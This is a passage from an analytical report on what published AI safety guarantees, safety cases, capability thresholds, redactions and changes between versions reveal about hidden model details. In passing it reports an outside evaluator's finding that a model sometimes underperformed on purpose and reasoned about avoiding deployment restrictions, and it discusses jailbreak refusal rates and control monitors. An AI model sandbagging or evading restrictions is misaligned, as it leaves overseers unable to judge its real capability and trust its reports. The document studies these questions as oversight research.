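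$$\delta \approx T\left[\,q\,\bar\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{t-1}{\sigma}\right) - (e^{\varepsilon}-1)\,\bar\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{t}{\sigma}\right)\right], \qquad t = \tfrac12 + \sigma^2 \ln\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{q}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $\bar\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$, and $t$ is the point beyond which one noisy result reveals more than $\varepsilon$ allows. VaultGemma's training used 100,000 steps, an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a $\sigma$ of about 0.614. With $\varepsilon = 2$ and the published $\delta$, the equation gives an $N$ of about 9.5 billion.

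This is close to the estimate from $1/\delta$ and further from the one based on the token count. For 12.7 billion sequences, the same formula gives $\delta$ of about $2.5 \times 10^{-11}$, so the published guarantee would still hold by a comfortable margin. The difference may arise because Google counted sequences after sampling documents at different rates and packing them together, which left fewer than 12.7 billion.

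The batch size of 517,989 also reflects the hardware. Google trained on 2,048 chips, each of which processed four sequences at a time, and combined 64 rounds for each update. That gives room for 524,288 sequences per batch, and 517,989 is 1.2 percent below that. The margin is there because the sampling method produces batches of varying size, which Google pads or cuts to fit. A reader who saw only 517,989 might guess that the real batch size was the next power of two.

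Google published all of these settings along with the weights, but stating the guarantee requires only $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the unit it protects. A reader could still guess the dataset's size from these three, but many combinations of batch size, steps and noise would fit them.

### Compressed size in generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model does on new data than on the data used to measure it. One family of these bounds depends on how far the developer can compress the model. The idea is that a model with a short description had little room to memorise the data, so its good results probably reflect real patterns. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first such bounds for large language models that were better than random guessing. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for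 Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, extended them to models with up to 70 billion parameters. With a compressed size of $C$ bits, $m$ data points and an error measure that spans a range $\Delta$, the gap is at most

$$\text{gap} = \Delta\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(1/\alpha)}{2m}}, \qquad C \approx \frac{2m}{\ln 2}\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{\Delta}\right)^2 .$$

A gap of 0.05 in an error rate ($\Delta = 1$) with 100 million data points implies a description of about 721,000 bits, or 90 kilobytes. A reader who overlooked $\Delta$ could be far off, because the same gap in an error measure with a range of 10 ($\Delta = 10$) would imply about 7,200 bits.

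The 90 kilobytes are the model's compressed size, not its parameter count. Some methods that Lotfi and colleagues compare store a model as a random seed and a short list of trained numbers, from which software can rebuild every weight. Two models with the same number of parameters can then have very different compressed sizes. Compressed size follows parameter count much more closely when the developer only rounds the weights, as Lotfi and colleagues did with three open LLaMA2 models. The table gives their bounds on how often each model's first choice for the next token is wrong. The last two columns are rough calculations that assume exactly two bits per weight and 1.2 trillion tokens.

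| Model | Bound on error | Compressed size | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 47.50% | 1.75 GB | 6 points |
| LLaMA2-13B | 47.85% | 3.25 GB | 9 points |
| LLaMA2-70B | 58.26% | 17.5 GB | 20 points |

A reader who knew only the gap of 20 points, the number of tokens and the two bits per weight would calculate that the model has 69 billion parameters. A reader who assumed four bits per weight would get about 35 billion. Neither could learn anything about training from the 1.2 trillion tokens, because the bound doesn't require the developer to measure the model on its own training data. Lotfi and colleagues did not know what data the LLaMA models had learned from.

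Newer bounds can instead shrink as models grow. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models whose size grows in proportion to their training data. Its bound depends on the number of parameters per token, the variance of the loss and the error from storing weights at limited precision. The first stays constant as these models grow and the other two fall, so larger models have smaller gaps. A small gap could therefore indicate either a small or a large model, depending on the formula.

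### Publishing a rounder bound

A developer can protect these numbers by publishing a weaker bound than the tests support. Suppose 29,956 clean trials justify "1 in 10,000", but the developer publishes "1 in 1,000" at the same confidence. The claim is still valid, and a reader can infer only that the developer ran at least 2,995 trials. If the developer commits in advance to choosing among 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the choice leaks at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits, by the capacity formula from the second section.

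For a customer who sends the system a million requests a month, rounding the bound raises the upper limit on average failures from 100 a month to 1,000. Some customers would then have to add safeguards they don't need or choose another supplier.

Hiding some numbers weakens the guarantee less. In conformal prediction, "at least 90 percent" holds for a calibration set of any size, so the developer can omit the upper limit of 0.901 without weakening the guarantee that matters for safety. The upper limit only shows that the model isn't reaching its coverage by returning needlessly large sets of answers. With randomized smoothing, a developer can report the accuracy at a radius of 0.5 and leave out the rest of the graph. At $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, this reveals only that the developer used at least 301 noisy copies per image, but users learn nothing about larger attacks. Rounding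 $\delta$ up from $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ to $10^{-9}$ in a privacy guarantee would suggest a dataset about a ninth as large, but it would also allow about nine times the chance of a complete failure.

Rounding also makes it hard to judge how thoroughly the developer tested. A bound of "at most 1 in 1,000" might come from 2,995 clean trials, from 29,956 with deliberate rounding, or from about 1.5 million with Hoeffding's inequality. An outsider cannot tell which, so a developer who tested ten times as much as necessary gets no credit. If rounded bounds became customary, a developer under commercial pressure could stop at 2,995 trials and publish the same bound as its more careful competitors.

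## What do threat models and inability claims reveal about capability?

A developer who argues that a model is too weak to do serious harm has to describe how weak it is. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of argument an *inability argument*. The developer claims that the model could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even with its weights published and every restriction removed.

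In the standard inability argument, a red team (a group that plays the attacker) lists ways to cause such an outcome with an unrestricted model. The team then designs *proxy tasks*, safe tests that the model should pass if it could carry out any of those plans. The developer shows that the model fails these tests even after being fine-tuned to pass them, and argues that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if it existed. The developer must also assume that the model will stay incapable during use and that the red team is nearly as inventive as real attackers.

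Clymer and colleagues compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant. In a control argument he is in jail, in a trustworthiness argument he doesn't steal, and in a deference argument the head of the security service vouches for the diamond's safety. Only the inability argument describes what the robber can do. But the control argument suggests that he could steal the diamond if he got out, because a robber who couldn't steal it wouldn't need to be in jail.

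### From the top claim to the test result

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out an inability argument about cyberattacks for a hypothetical model.

| Step | Claim in the template | What it reveals about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Very little, since good safeguards could also keep the risk low |
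| Kinds of attack | Tests cover conventional attacks, and monitoring after release covers novel ones | The developer has no measured limit on novel attacks |
| Risk model | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacks on critical infrastructure | An upper limit on ability, for one attacker, method and target |
| Proxy tasks | The model scores below the apprentice threshold on two sets of hacking exercises | The tasks that the developer considers closest to danger, and a maximum score |
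| Evaluation setup | The model works on its own, with occasional help from a person | Whether the developer is worried about chatbots, agents or both |
| Elicitation | Evaluators tried prompts, tools and fine-tuning | The effort spent drawing the ability out |
| Sandbagging | The model did not underperform on purpose | The developer considers deliberate underperformance possible |

The hacking exercises are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. To set the threshold, evaluators measure or estimate how well an apprentice, someone with one to three years' experience, does on the same exercises with only internet search. If apprentices solve 12 out of 40, the model can solve up to 11 and the claim that it is below their level still holds.

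Clymer and colleagues recommend showing a margin of safety as well, because people may find better ways to use a model after its release. If the developer claims a margin of at least five exercises, the maximum score falls to 7, so the stronger guarantee gives readers a tighter limit on the model's ability.

A developer's account of elicitation is a clue to the kind of attacker it has in mind. Goemans and colleagues ask for limited elicitation effort when the attacker is unsophisticated, and for the best known methods when the attacker is highly skilled. So a developer who describes months of fine-tuning and custom tools is probably worried about skilled attackers.

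The published limit may also be too low. Evaluators under commercial pressure have an incentive to pick tasks that the model does badly on, and a state may have private data on vulnerabilities that would make its own fine-tuning more effective. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that existing models were very unlikely to be able to sandbag. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model sometimes underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases reasoned explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo also warned that the model's growing ability to sabotage AI research may reduce confidence in arguments that rely mainly on inability.

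Feakins and colleagues criticise the template from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering. They point out that it gives evidence for the claim about novel attacks but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough. They also object that safety cases for AI concentrate on the finished model, whereas an aerospace safety case covers decisions made throughout development. A safety case that met this objection would be better and would reveal more about the system. It might explain, for example, how the developer had changed the training to limit knowledge of weapons.

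### Attackers, budgets and judges

Goemans and colleagues rank seven kinds of attacker, from a novice with no technical skill to a well-resourced nation state. The four lowest tiers all have budgets of up to $1,000. A moderately resourced state spends $1 million to $10 million on an operation, and a well-resourced one up to $1 billion. A stated budget is therefore enough to tell an individual from a state, but telling a novice from a professional with ten years' experience requires a stated skill level.

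The template asks developers to test at least the easiest routes to harm, on the reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. If a published inability claim covers only expert attackers, readers may suspect that the developer could not rule out substantial help for beginners.

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons follow a similar order, with CB-1 covering known weapons and CB-2 novel ones. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, which sets a lower and an upper limit on what the model can do. The upper limit depends on how CB-2 is defined. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to describe a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support. It now describes one that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout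 the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 even though it thought that the model, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The choice of what to defend against also suggests which capabilities worry a developer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These protections aim to stop the model from guiding someone through the many steps of making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but not to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula for sarin. This suggests that Anthropic was worried about sustained help with a whole project. The security measures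 target "sophisticated non-state attackers", so they don't imply that a state could not steal the weights.

Other premises set a lower limit on ability. In the debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues, people cannot check the agent's answers directly, so its work must exceed what its human judges can evaluate. If a guarantee assumes that the judge is weaker than the model, and the judge is a model sold to the public, anyone can test the judge to get a rough minimum for the hidden model's ability.

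OpenAI says on *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, that it sends suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, "a less cyber-capable model". But the ranking depends on the test. In OpenAI's own simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80 percent of the scenarios and GPT-5.2-Thinking passed 47 percent. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, GPT-5.2-Thinking did better on network attacks (100 percent to 86) and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (80 percent to 72), and the two tied on evading detection. Irregular ran the models with different software, which may explain part of the difference.

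A developer can also put an upper limit on a model's capability by comparing it with another model, without giving a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic also found Claude Sonnet 5 less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research and development, and described Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 in this area and not close to replacing Anthropic's own researchers. From these two comparisons alone, a reader can infer that Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 are probably not close to replacing them either.

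### When the argument changes

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and eventually on deference to AI advisers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives the reason: if capabilities keep growing, models will eventually cross dangerous thresholds, and developers will have to argue that nobody will use those capabilities to cause unacceptable harm. A developer who switches from inability to safeguards therefore discloses something about the model even without publishing a test result. (A claim that quietly disappears can have the same effect.)

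How much the switch discloses depends on how cautious the developer is. Suppose a reader gives a new model a 30 percent chance of having crossed a threshold. The developer always strengthens its safeguards for a model that has, and does so as a precaution for 40 percent of models that have not. When the developer announces stronger safeguards, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.4} \approx 0.52 .$$

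If the developer took the precaution for 90 percent of the weaker models, the probability would rise only to 32 percent.

Anthropic's move to ASL-3 was precautionary. Its rules at the time required stronger protections for any model that it had not shown to be far enough below a threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) says the company had begun preparing these protections for future models, although its latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them, but it had ruled out the need for the next level up. Readers learned that Opus 4 was either above the threshold or too close to it for Anthropic to be sure.

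OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model with High cyber capability. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. In November 2025, OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but expected models to reach that level soon. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* still placed GPT-5.2-Codex below it. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could no longer rule that level out.

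OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass a threshold for all three, so the new label implied a minimum level in each. The system card also shows that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. OpenAI linked consistency to CVE-Bench, a test on flaws in real web applications, where GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 percent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent. If CVE-Bench was the test that GPT-5.2-Codex failed, the threshold lies between those scores. Each model made three attempts at each of 34 challenges, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102.

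A new label can therefore reflect a small improvement. The gain was larger on the simulated network attacks, from 8 of 15 scenarios to 12. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High level as a conservative choice and notes that the model completed none of the scenarios in one demanding test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached High. Yet Fortune (2026) quoted a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'". Readers who relied on the post would have drawn a firmer conclusion than the evidence supported.

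On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model, and was pausing internal work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements. The framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, so a reader might have guessed from the pause alone which threshold was in question. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level.

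The word "Critical" is somewhat ambiguous because a model can qualify in either of two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish when given only a general goal. OpenAI's published evidence mostly concerns the first condition. For example, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. Readers can be fairly confident that Astra met this condition, but the evidence for the second is thinner.

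OpenAI also had to broaden its threat model beyond malicious users to include Astra itself, which might take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. This shows that OpenAI thinks Astra could cause serious cyber harm without a malicious user.

### Assuming the worst

Control arguments already assume the worst about intentions, which is that some users and some copies of the model will try the most damaging strategy available to them. A developer could also assume the worst about ability and write every guarantee as if the model could carry out any attack in the threat model. This would hide the model's capability level only if the developer used the same wording for weak models, and not just for models for which an inability argument has failed.

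A developer who assumes that the model has the ability needed for an attack must rely entirely on the safeguards. Suppose the developer wants attacks to succeed at most once in 10,000 attempts. If tests support a 1 percent chance that the model has the ability, the safeguards can fail against a capable model up to once in 100 attempts. If the developer assumes that the model has it, they can fail at most once in 10,000. By the zero-failure formula, this raises the number of trials needed without a failure, at 95 percent confidence, from 299 to 29,956. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so independent trials would probably overstate the protection.

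Present safeguards need several layers to approach such a standard. OpenAI tested Astra with cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and it refused 91.5 percent of requests. For only 1 in 10,000 requests to succeed, classifiers and account monitoring would have to stop all but about 1 in 850 of those that Astra did not refuse. *Safety cases for frontier AI* warns that arguments from control, trustworthiness and deference lack well-established methods and have not faced a real-world stress test. A safety case that assumes the worst therefore has to rely on these less mature arguments instead of the best-understood kind.

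Safeguards also burden users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. A developer who assumed that every model was dangerously capable would impose similar interruptions on users of models too weak to need safeguards. The guarantee would also have to describe the safeguards in more detail, and some of those details are dangerous to publish. OpenAI's public account of GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards omits information that might help attackers.

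A developer can reveal less about capability by publishing a judgement about overall risk. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall risk. "Catastrophic risk remains low" could describe a weak model or a strong one with good safeguards. This conceals the model's level of capability, but it also means readers can't judge whether the safeguards are good enough for the model.

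### Should developers hide capability levels?

Criminals can learn from a published capability level which model is worth stealing or jailbreaking. The supporting evidence can help them more. Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex was particularly useful to moderately skilled operators, and the system card lists attacks that the model failed, including one that required it to evade detection software. An attacker could use this to decide which parts of an operation to give to the model and which to a person.

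Rivals can also use capability levels. If a company states whether its model can replace research engineers, they can estimate how much it might be gaining from its own AI, and they may cut corners to keep up. OpenAI's framework has a provision for when another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But a company can't apply that provision sensibly unless it knows how dangerous the other system is. If levels were secret, it might assume the worst and lower its own standards without cause.

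Secrecy also achieves less than it seems to when a model is on public sale, because attackers can buy access and try the model on their own targets, although refusals and monitoring slow them down. Secrecy would most hurt people who have no reason or resources to run such tests. Operators of hospitals and power grids, for example, had 27 days' warning between the announcement about Astra on August 7 and its release on September 3, when OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) restated the Critical level. They could have used that time to install overdue security updates.

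Regulators need to know the model's capability level to interpret the rest of the guarantee. A refusal rate of 91.5 percent might be ample for a model that can do little harm and inadequate for one that finds unknown flaws in browsers. Likewise, no one can properly review the risk assessments covered by OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* without knowing what the model can do. Regulators most need this information for models that a company uses only internally, because outsiders cannot test them and a model might take unauthorised actions before any release.

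The argument for secrecy is much stronger for the elicitation methods than for the level. Anyone who obtained the weights might be able to reuse the prompts, tools and fine-tuning data that drew out a dangerous ability, whereas an attacker can't learn how to get past Astra's safeguards from the word "Critical".

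## What do redactions, silence and changes between versions reveal?

Readers can also learn from what a developer leaves out, if they know roughly when the developer would have included it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the extreme case with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may say as little as he likes, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", a rational buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the box has no label, the buyer concludes that it is empty. The seller foresees this and discloses the exact number.

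Economists call this result *unravelling*. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a version for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything missing is as bad as it could be. A reader who treated safety guarantees this way would take "at most 1 in 1,000" as the best bound the developer could support, even if the developer had rounded it up.

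Suppose an inability claim holds for 70 percent of new models, and developers never publish it when it fails. If they publish it in a share $r$ of the cases in which it holds, then

$$P(\text{fails} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7\,(1-r)} .$$

If developers always publish a claim that holds ($r = 1$), silence proves that the claim fails. If they publish such a claim 60 percent of the time ($r = 0.6$), silence raises the probability of failure from 0.30 to about 0.52. Nearly half of the silent developers then have a model for which the claim holds and are wrongly suspected. At $r = 0.1$, silence raises the probability only to 0.32.

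### When silence is not an admission

Grossman's argument covers statements that are very easy to make and verify, such as the weight of a diamond, but not a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. A certificate for the digit classifier is like the diamond's weight, because a small program can check it. A claim that a system lacks an ability is closer to the doctor's claim, since no developer can easily prove that nobody will ever get the system to show it. Publishing can also help rivals and attackers, which gives developers with good results another reason to stay silent.

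To infer failure from silence, the reader must also know that the developer knows whether the inability claim is true. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* argues that unravelling fails when a buyer is unsure whether the seller knows the quality. If only half of all developers test the claim, and all who confirm it publish, silence raises the probability of failure only to 0.46, because the reader cannot tell a developer whose model failed the test from one who never ran it.

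Milgrom makes the even stronger assumption that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Someone reading a list of passed tests can rarely verify such a claim. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If a safety case gave 5 results from a known set of 20 comparable tests, a sceptical reader would make the same assumption about the other 15.

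Both models also assume that everyone agrees on which news is good. A failed inability claim worries a regulator but may attract customers. OpenAI's chief executive, for example, announced a "High" cyber rating in a public post. Silence is harder to interpret when a company might gain from either answer.

Readers are often less suspicious than the theory assumes. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders tended to disclose favourable information and withhold the rest. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of safety guarantees seldom get such feedback, because a hidden weakness may never come to light. Specialists who know what developers usually publish will therefore probably learn more from a gap than the public will.

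### Refusing to confirm or deny

A developer can try to make silence uninformative by giving the same non-answer whatever the truth is. The best-known example is the CIA's reply to a request for records about a classified project involving a ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*. According to the US Office of Government Information Services, or OGIS (2024), a journalist requested the records after a burglary led to details of the project leaking. The leak did not count as official acknowledgement, but confirming that the records existed would have. The CIA replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" their existence, which is now called a Glomar response.

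*When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*, guidance for public bodies from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, describes several tribunal decisions that explain the reasons for such refusals. British prosecutors refuse to say whether they hold information about anyone's extradition until the person is arrested. If they refused only when they held information, a wanted person could take a refusal as a warning to flee. The Ministry of Defence refused to confirm or deny that it had information about certain advanced weapons, because a denial could have assured a hostile power that it needed no countermeasures. A developer faces the same problem if someone asks whether its monitoring looks for a particular kind of attack.

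Suppose one developer in ten trains its models through debate and wants to hide this. If the other nine say that they do not, a refusal to answer identifies the tenth. If 80 percent of the others deny it and 20 percent refuse to answer, a refusal raises the probability from 10 percent to

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 36\% .$$

The probability stays at 10 percent only if all developers refuse. This disadvantages developers with nothing to hide, who give up the chance to reassure their customers. Each of them has a reason to abandon the policy and deny it, which starts the unravelling again. A single company can enforce the policy across its own models more easily than a whole industry can.

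Refusing to confirm information can still be useful when rumours about it are public. In a case that the ICO describes, a BBC documentary had already reported that British police used agents to infiltrate a political party. The tribunal still let the police refuse to confirm or deny that they held information, because official confirmation would give people firmer grounds for conclusions. Similarly, a developer can leave outsiders in some doubt about a model's width by declining to confirm their estimate.

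The refusal also has to be consistent over time. The Isle of Man Government's *Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (2017) warns that if an authority first says it does not hold some information and later refuses to confirm or deny holding it, people may conclude that it has since acquired the information.

### What changes between versions

Successive versions of a guarantee leak in the same way. Suppose the first version includes the premise that the model's weights do not change during use, and the second is identical except that this premise is gone. The second version on its own reveals little, because many guarantees never mention the subject. Someone who has both can ask why the developer removed the premise. Say there was a 10 percent chance that the developer had begun updating the model in use, in which case the premise had to go, and that otherwise editors would have cut it 5 percent of the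 time. The probability of updating rises to

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 69\% .$$

Removing a test input from a guarantee can help an attacker. If the guarantee for the digit classifier covers 100 images in one release and only 99 of them in the next, the missing image is a good place for an attacker to start.

Developers do not always point out such changes. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, studied safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies explain how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Zhu collected the public versions from twelve developers, traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, and compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision. For 64 percent of these changes, the accounts did not identify the change and its direction, and for 30 percent they did not even mention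 the general class of commitment. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The accounts left out 70 percent of the weakenings but only 52 percent of the strengthenings. A language model did the first round of coding and no other person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

A change missing from the changelog is still visible to anyone who saved both files and compares them. Rivals and determined attackers are likely to do that, so an incomplete changelog mostly hides the change from ordinary readers. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file at the same address or under the same version label without giving it a new identifier. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has a changelog that describes four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so new readers cannot check the changelog against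 them. Withdrawing a text doesn't remove copies from private or public collections, and fourteen of the files in Zhu's collection came from the Internet Archive.

Anthropic has published a *redline*, a copy with every edit marked, for each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. Zhu checked one revision in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes. By the stricter standard, a reader with only the version history and changelog would have missed two of them. A redline saves readers the work of comparing the files themselves, and it reveals little to rivals because they could make the same comparison.

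### Harmless statements that identify a design together

Two statements can together identify a system that neither identifies alone. Suppose a reader knows that a guardrail is one of the three classifiers that Kezins and colleagues studied, each built from a different model (BERT, GPT-2 or Llama-3.1-8B). One document says that the last hidden state has 768 numbers, which fits the base version of BERT and the smallest GPT-2. Another says that the classifier uses the representation of the final token, which fits GPT-2 and Llama. Only GPT-2 fits both statements.

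Either document on its own raises a reader's chance of guessing correctly from one third to one half, which leaks about 0.58 bits. Reading the other document then raises that chance from one half to certainty, which leaks a full bit. A reviewer who assessed each document separately would approve leaks totaling about 1.17 bits, but the two documents together leak about 1.58.

American secrecy law recognises this problem. FOIA Advisor's *Q&A* describes a "mosaic" or "compilation" theory that lets a government agency protect a set of unclassified records if together they would threaten national security.

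A developer therefore needs a running total of how much information could be revealed by everything it publishes about a system, including system cards, regulatory filings and outside evaluators' reports. Adding the documents' capacity limits gives a cautious total, though the true figure may be lower if the documents overlap. The total should never reset when a new version comes out, because readers keep the old ones.

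### Can readers recover what a redaction removes?

Redaction often fails because the remaining text implies the missing part. If a developer blacks out the number of trials but leaves "no failures" and "at most 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence", the zero-failure formula gives the missing number, 29,956.

In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) tested how well language models remove information that readers could infer. They collected 514 texts: 342 emails from the energy company Enron, 136 from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State, and 36 student essays. They also wrote 187 security policies, such as "instructor names must be kept confidential", and listed 8,053 propositions that a reader could infer from the texts. A text might imply a proposition without stating it. For example, a remark about attending a meeting at a company might suggest that the writer works there.

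A separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged which propositions a reader could still infer from each redacted text. The *security score* is the share of sensitive propositions that the redaction removed, and the *utility score* is the share of other propositions that survived. The team tested eleven models with three approaches. *Masking* deletes sensitive words and phrases. *Adversarial redaction* has a model rewrite the text to remove whatever violates the policy. *Iterative redaction* runs the rewritten text through the model again. The table gives the results for GPT-5-mini, which had the highest security score.

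| Method, with GPT-5-mini | Sensitive propositions removed | Other propositions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 41.8% | 75.8% |
| Adversarial redaction, one round | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| Adversarial redaction, two rounds | 80.9% | 37.6% |

Even the best setting left about one in five sensitive propositions inferable, and it removed more than three fifths of the harmless content. If a safety case contained ten sensitive facts and each had an independent 80.9 percent chance of removal, all ten would be removed only about 12 percent of the time. Masking, the method closest to blacking out words, removed at most 51.6 percent of sensitive propositions with any model.

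These figures may not carry over to safety guarantees, which are more technical than emails, and newer models may do better. The judge missed 1.45 percent of propositions that the original texts supported, and it wrongly accepted 2.62 percent after the team had removed the supporting evidence. Its training data may also have included the Enron emails, in which case it could have used memorized text that a redaction had hidden. The judge was given each proposition and only had to decide whether the text supported it, so the test is closer to a rival checking a guess than to one starting without a guess.

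Rewriting a guarantee could also make it false by adding an invented premise. When Jeon and colleagues looked for new claims in texts that GPT-4.1 had rewritten, 3.36 percent had no support in the original. Such inventions may do little harm elsewhere, as when a rewritten email contains an invented name.

They also had a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, redact texts piece by piece, without seeing what came later. Its security score fell from 64.1 to 55.2 percent because some passages were sensitive only in light of later ones. A company that redacts a series of publications has the same problem, since it cannot take back a January sentence that a June report makes revealing.

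### Fixing the publication rule in advance

A developer can remove much of the guesswork by announcing, before it knows the results, what it will publish in each case. The table compares four such rules for the inability claim that holds with probability 0.7, assuming readers know the rule and the developer follows it. The last column gives the average Shannon leakage.

| Rule | Probability that the claim fails, given silence | Leakage |
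|---|---|---|
| Publish whether or not it holds | No silence occurs | 0.88 bits |
| Publish only if it holds | 100% | 0.88 bits |
| Publish in 60% of the cases in which it holds | 52% | 0.30 bits |
| Never publish | 30% | 0 bits |

If readers know that a developer publishes only good results, its silence reveals a failure, so this policy leaks as much as publishing everything. Never publishing hides the result completely, but then nobody can rely on the claim. Publishing at the developer's discretion leaks less than publishing everything, but it casts doubt on models that meet the claim, and in practice readers don't know the 60 percent figure.

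Current frameworks leave developers much discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one whose developer aims to share relevant information with governments when a model poses a serious unmitigated risk. The developer decides what to share, and does not commit to publishing evaluation reports when it deploys a model. If that developer publishes no report, a reader has little basis for choosing a value of $r$.

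A firm rule would have to name the claims, the tests and the publication date, and list the permitted wordings, including "does not hold" and "not tested". It would also have to specify which kinds of detail the developer will always redact, even when the detail is harmless or flattering. For instance, a developer that will not disclose its training methods can't make an exception for a model trained in the ordinary way.

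Someone other than the developer may need to apply the rule. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers could have a limited time to correct errors and request redactions in an outside evaluator's report, while the evaluator keeps editorial control. Zhu argues that developers who revise a document should have to list every change, because their reasons for the revision may not identify what changed.

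The developer also can't change the rule once a result is in. If it dropped "does not hold" from the permitted wordings a week after testing, readers would guess that the test had failed. A new rule should therefore apply only to tests that have not begun, and the developer has to publish a failure on the promised date even if the model is about to go on sale.

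## Does a guarantee stated only over an interface still mean anything?

A developer who wants to keep a component secret can avoid much of the trouble with redaction by proving a guarantee that doesn't depend on the component. Such a guarantee mentions only the interface, meaning the inputs and outputs through which the rest of the system uses the component. If the proof holds for every component with that interface, the statement would be the same for all of them, so it reveals nothing more about the one in use.

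For some properties, a claim that covers every possible component, including a broken or malicious one, is as strong as anyone could want, even if it sounds too general to be useful.

### A braking rule for any controller

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s towards a line it must not cross. A controller decides ten times a second whether to brake or accelerate, and nobody outside the company that built it knows how it decides. The brakes slow the vehicle at 5 m/s², and the motor accelerates it at up to 2 m/s².

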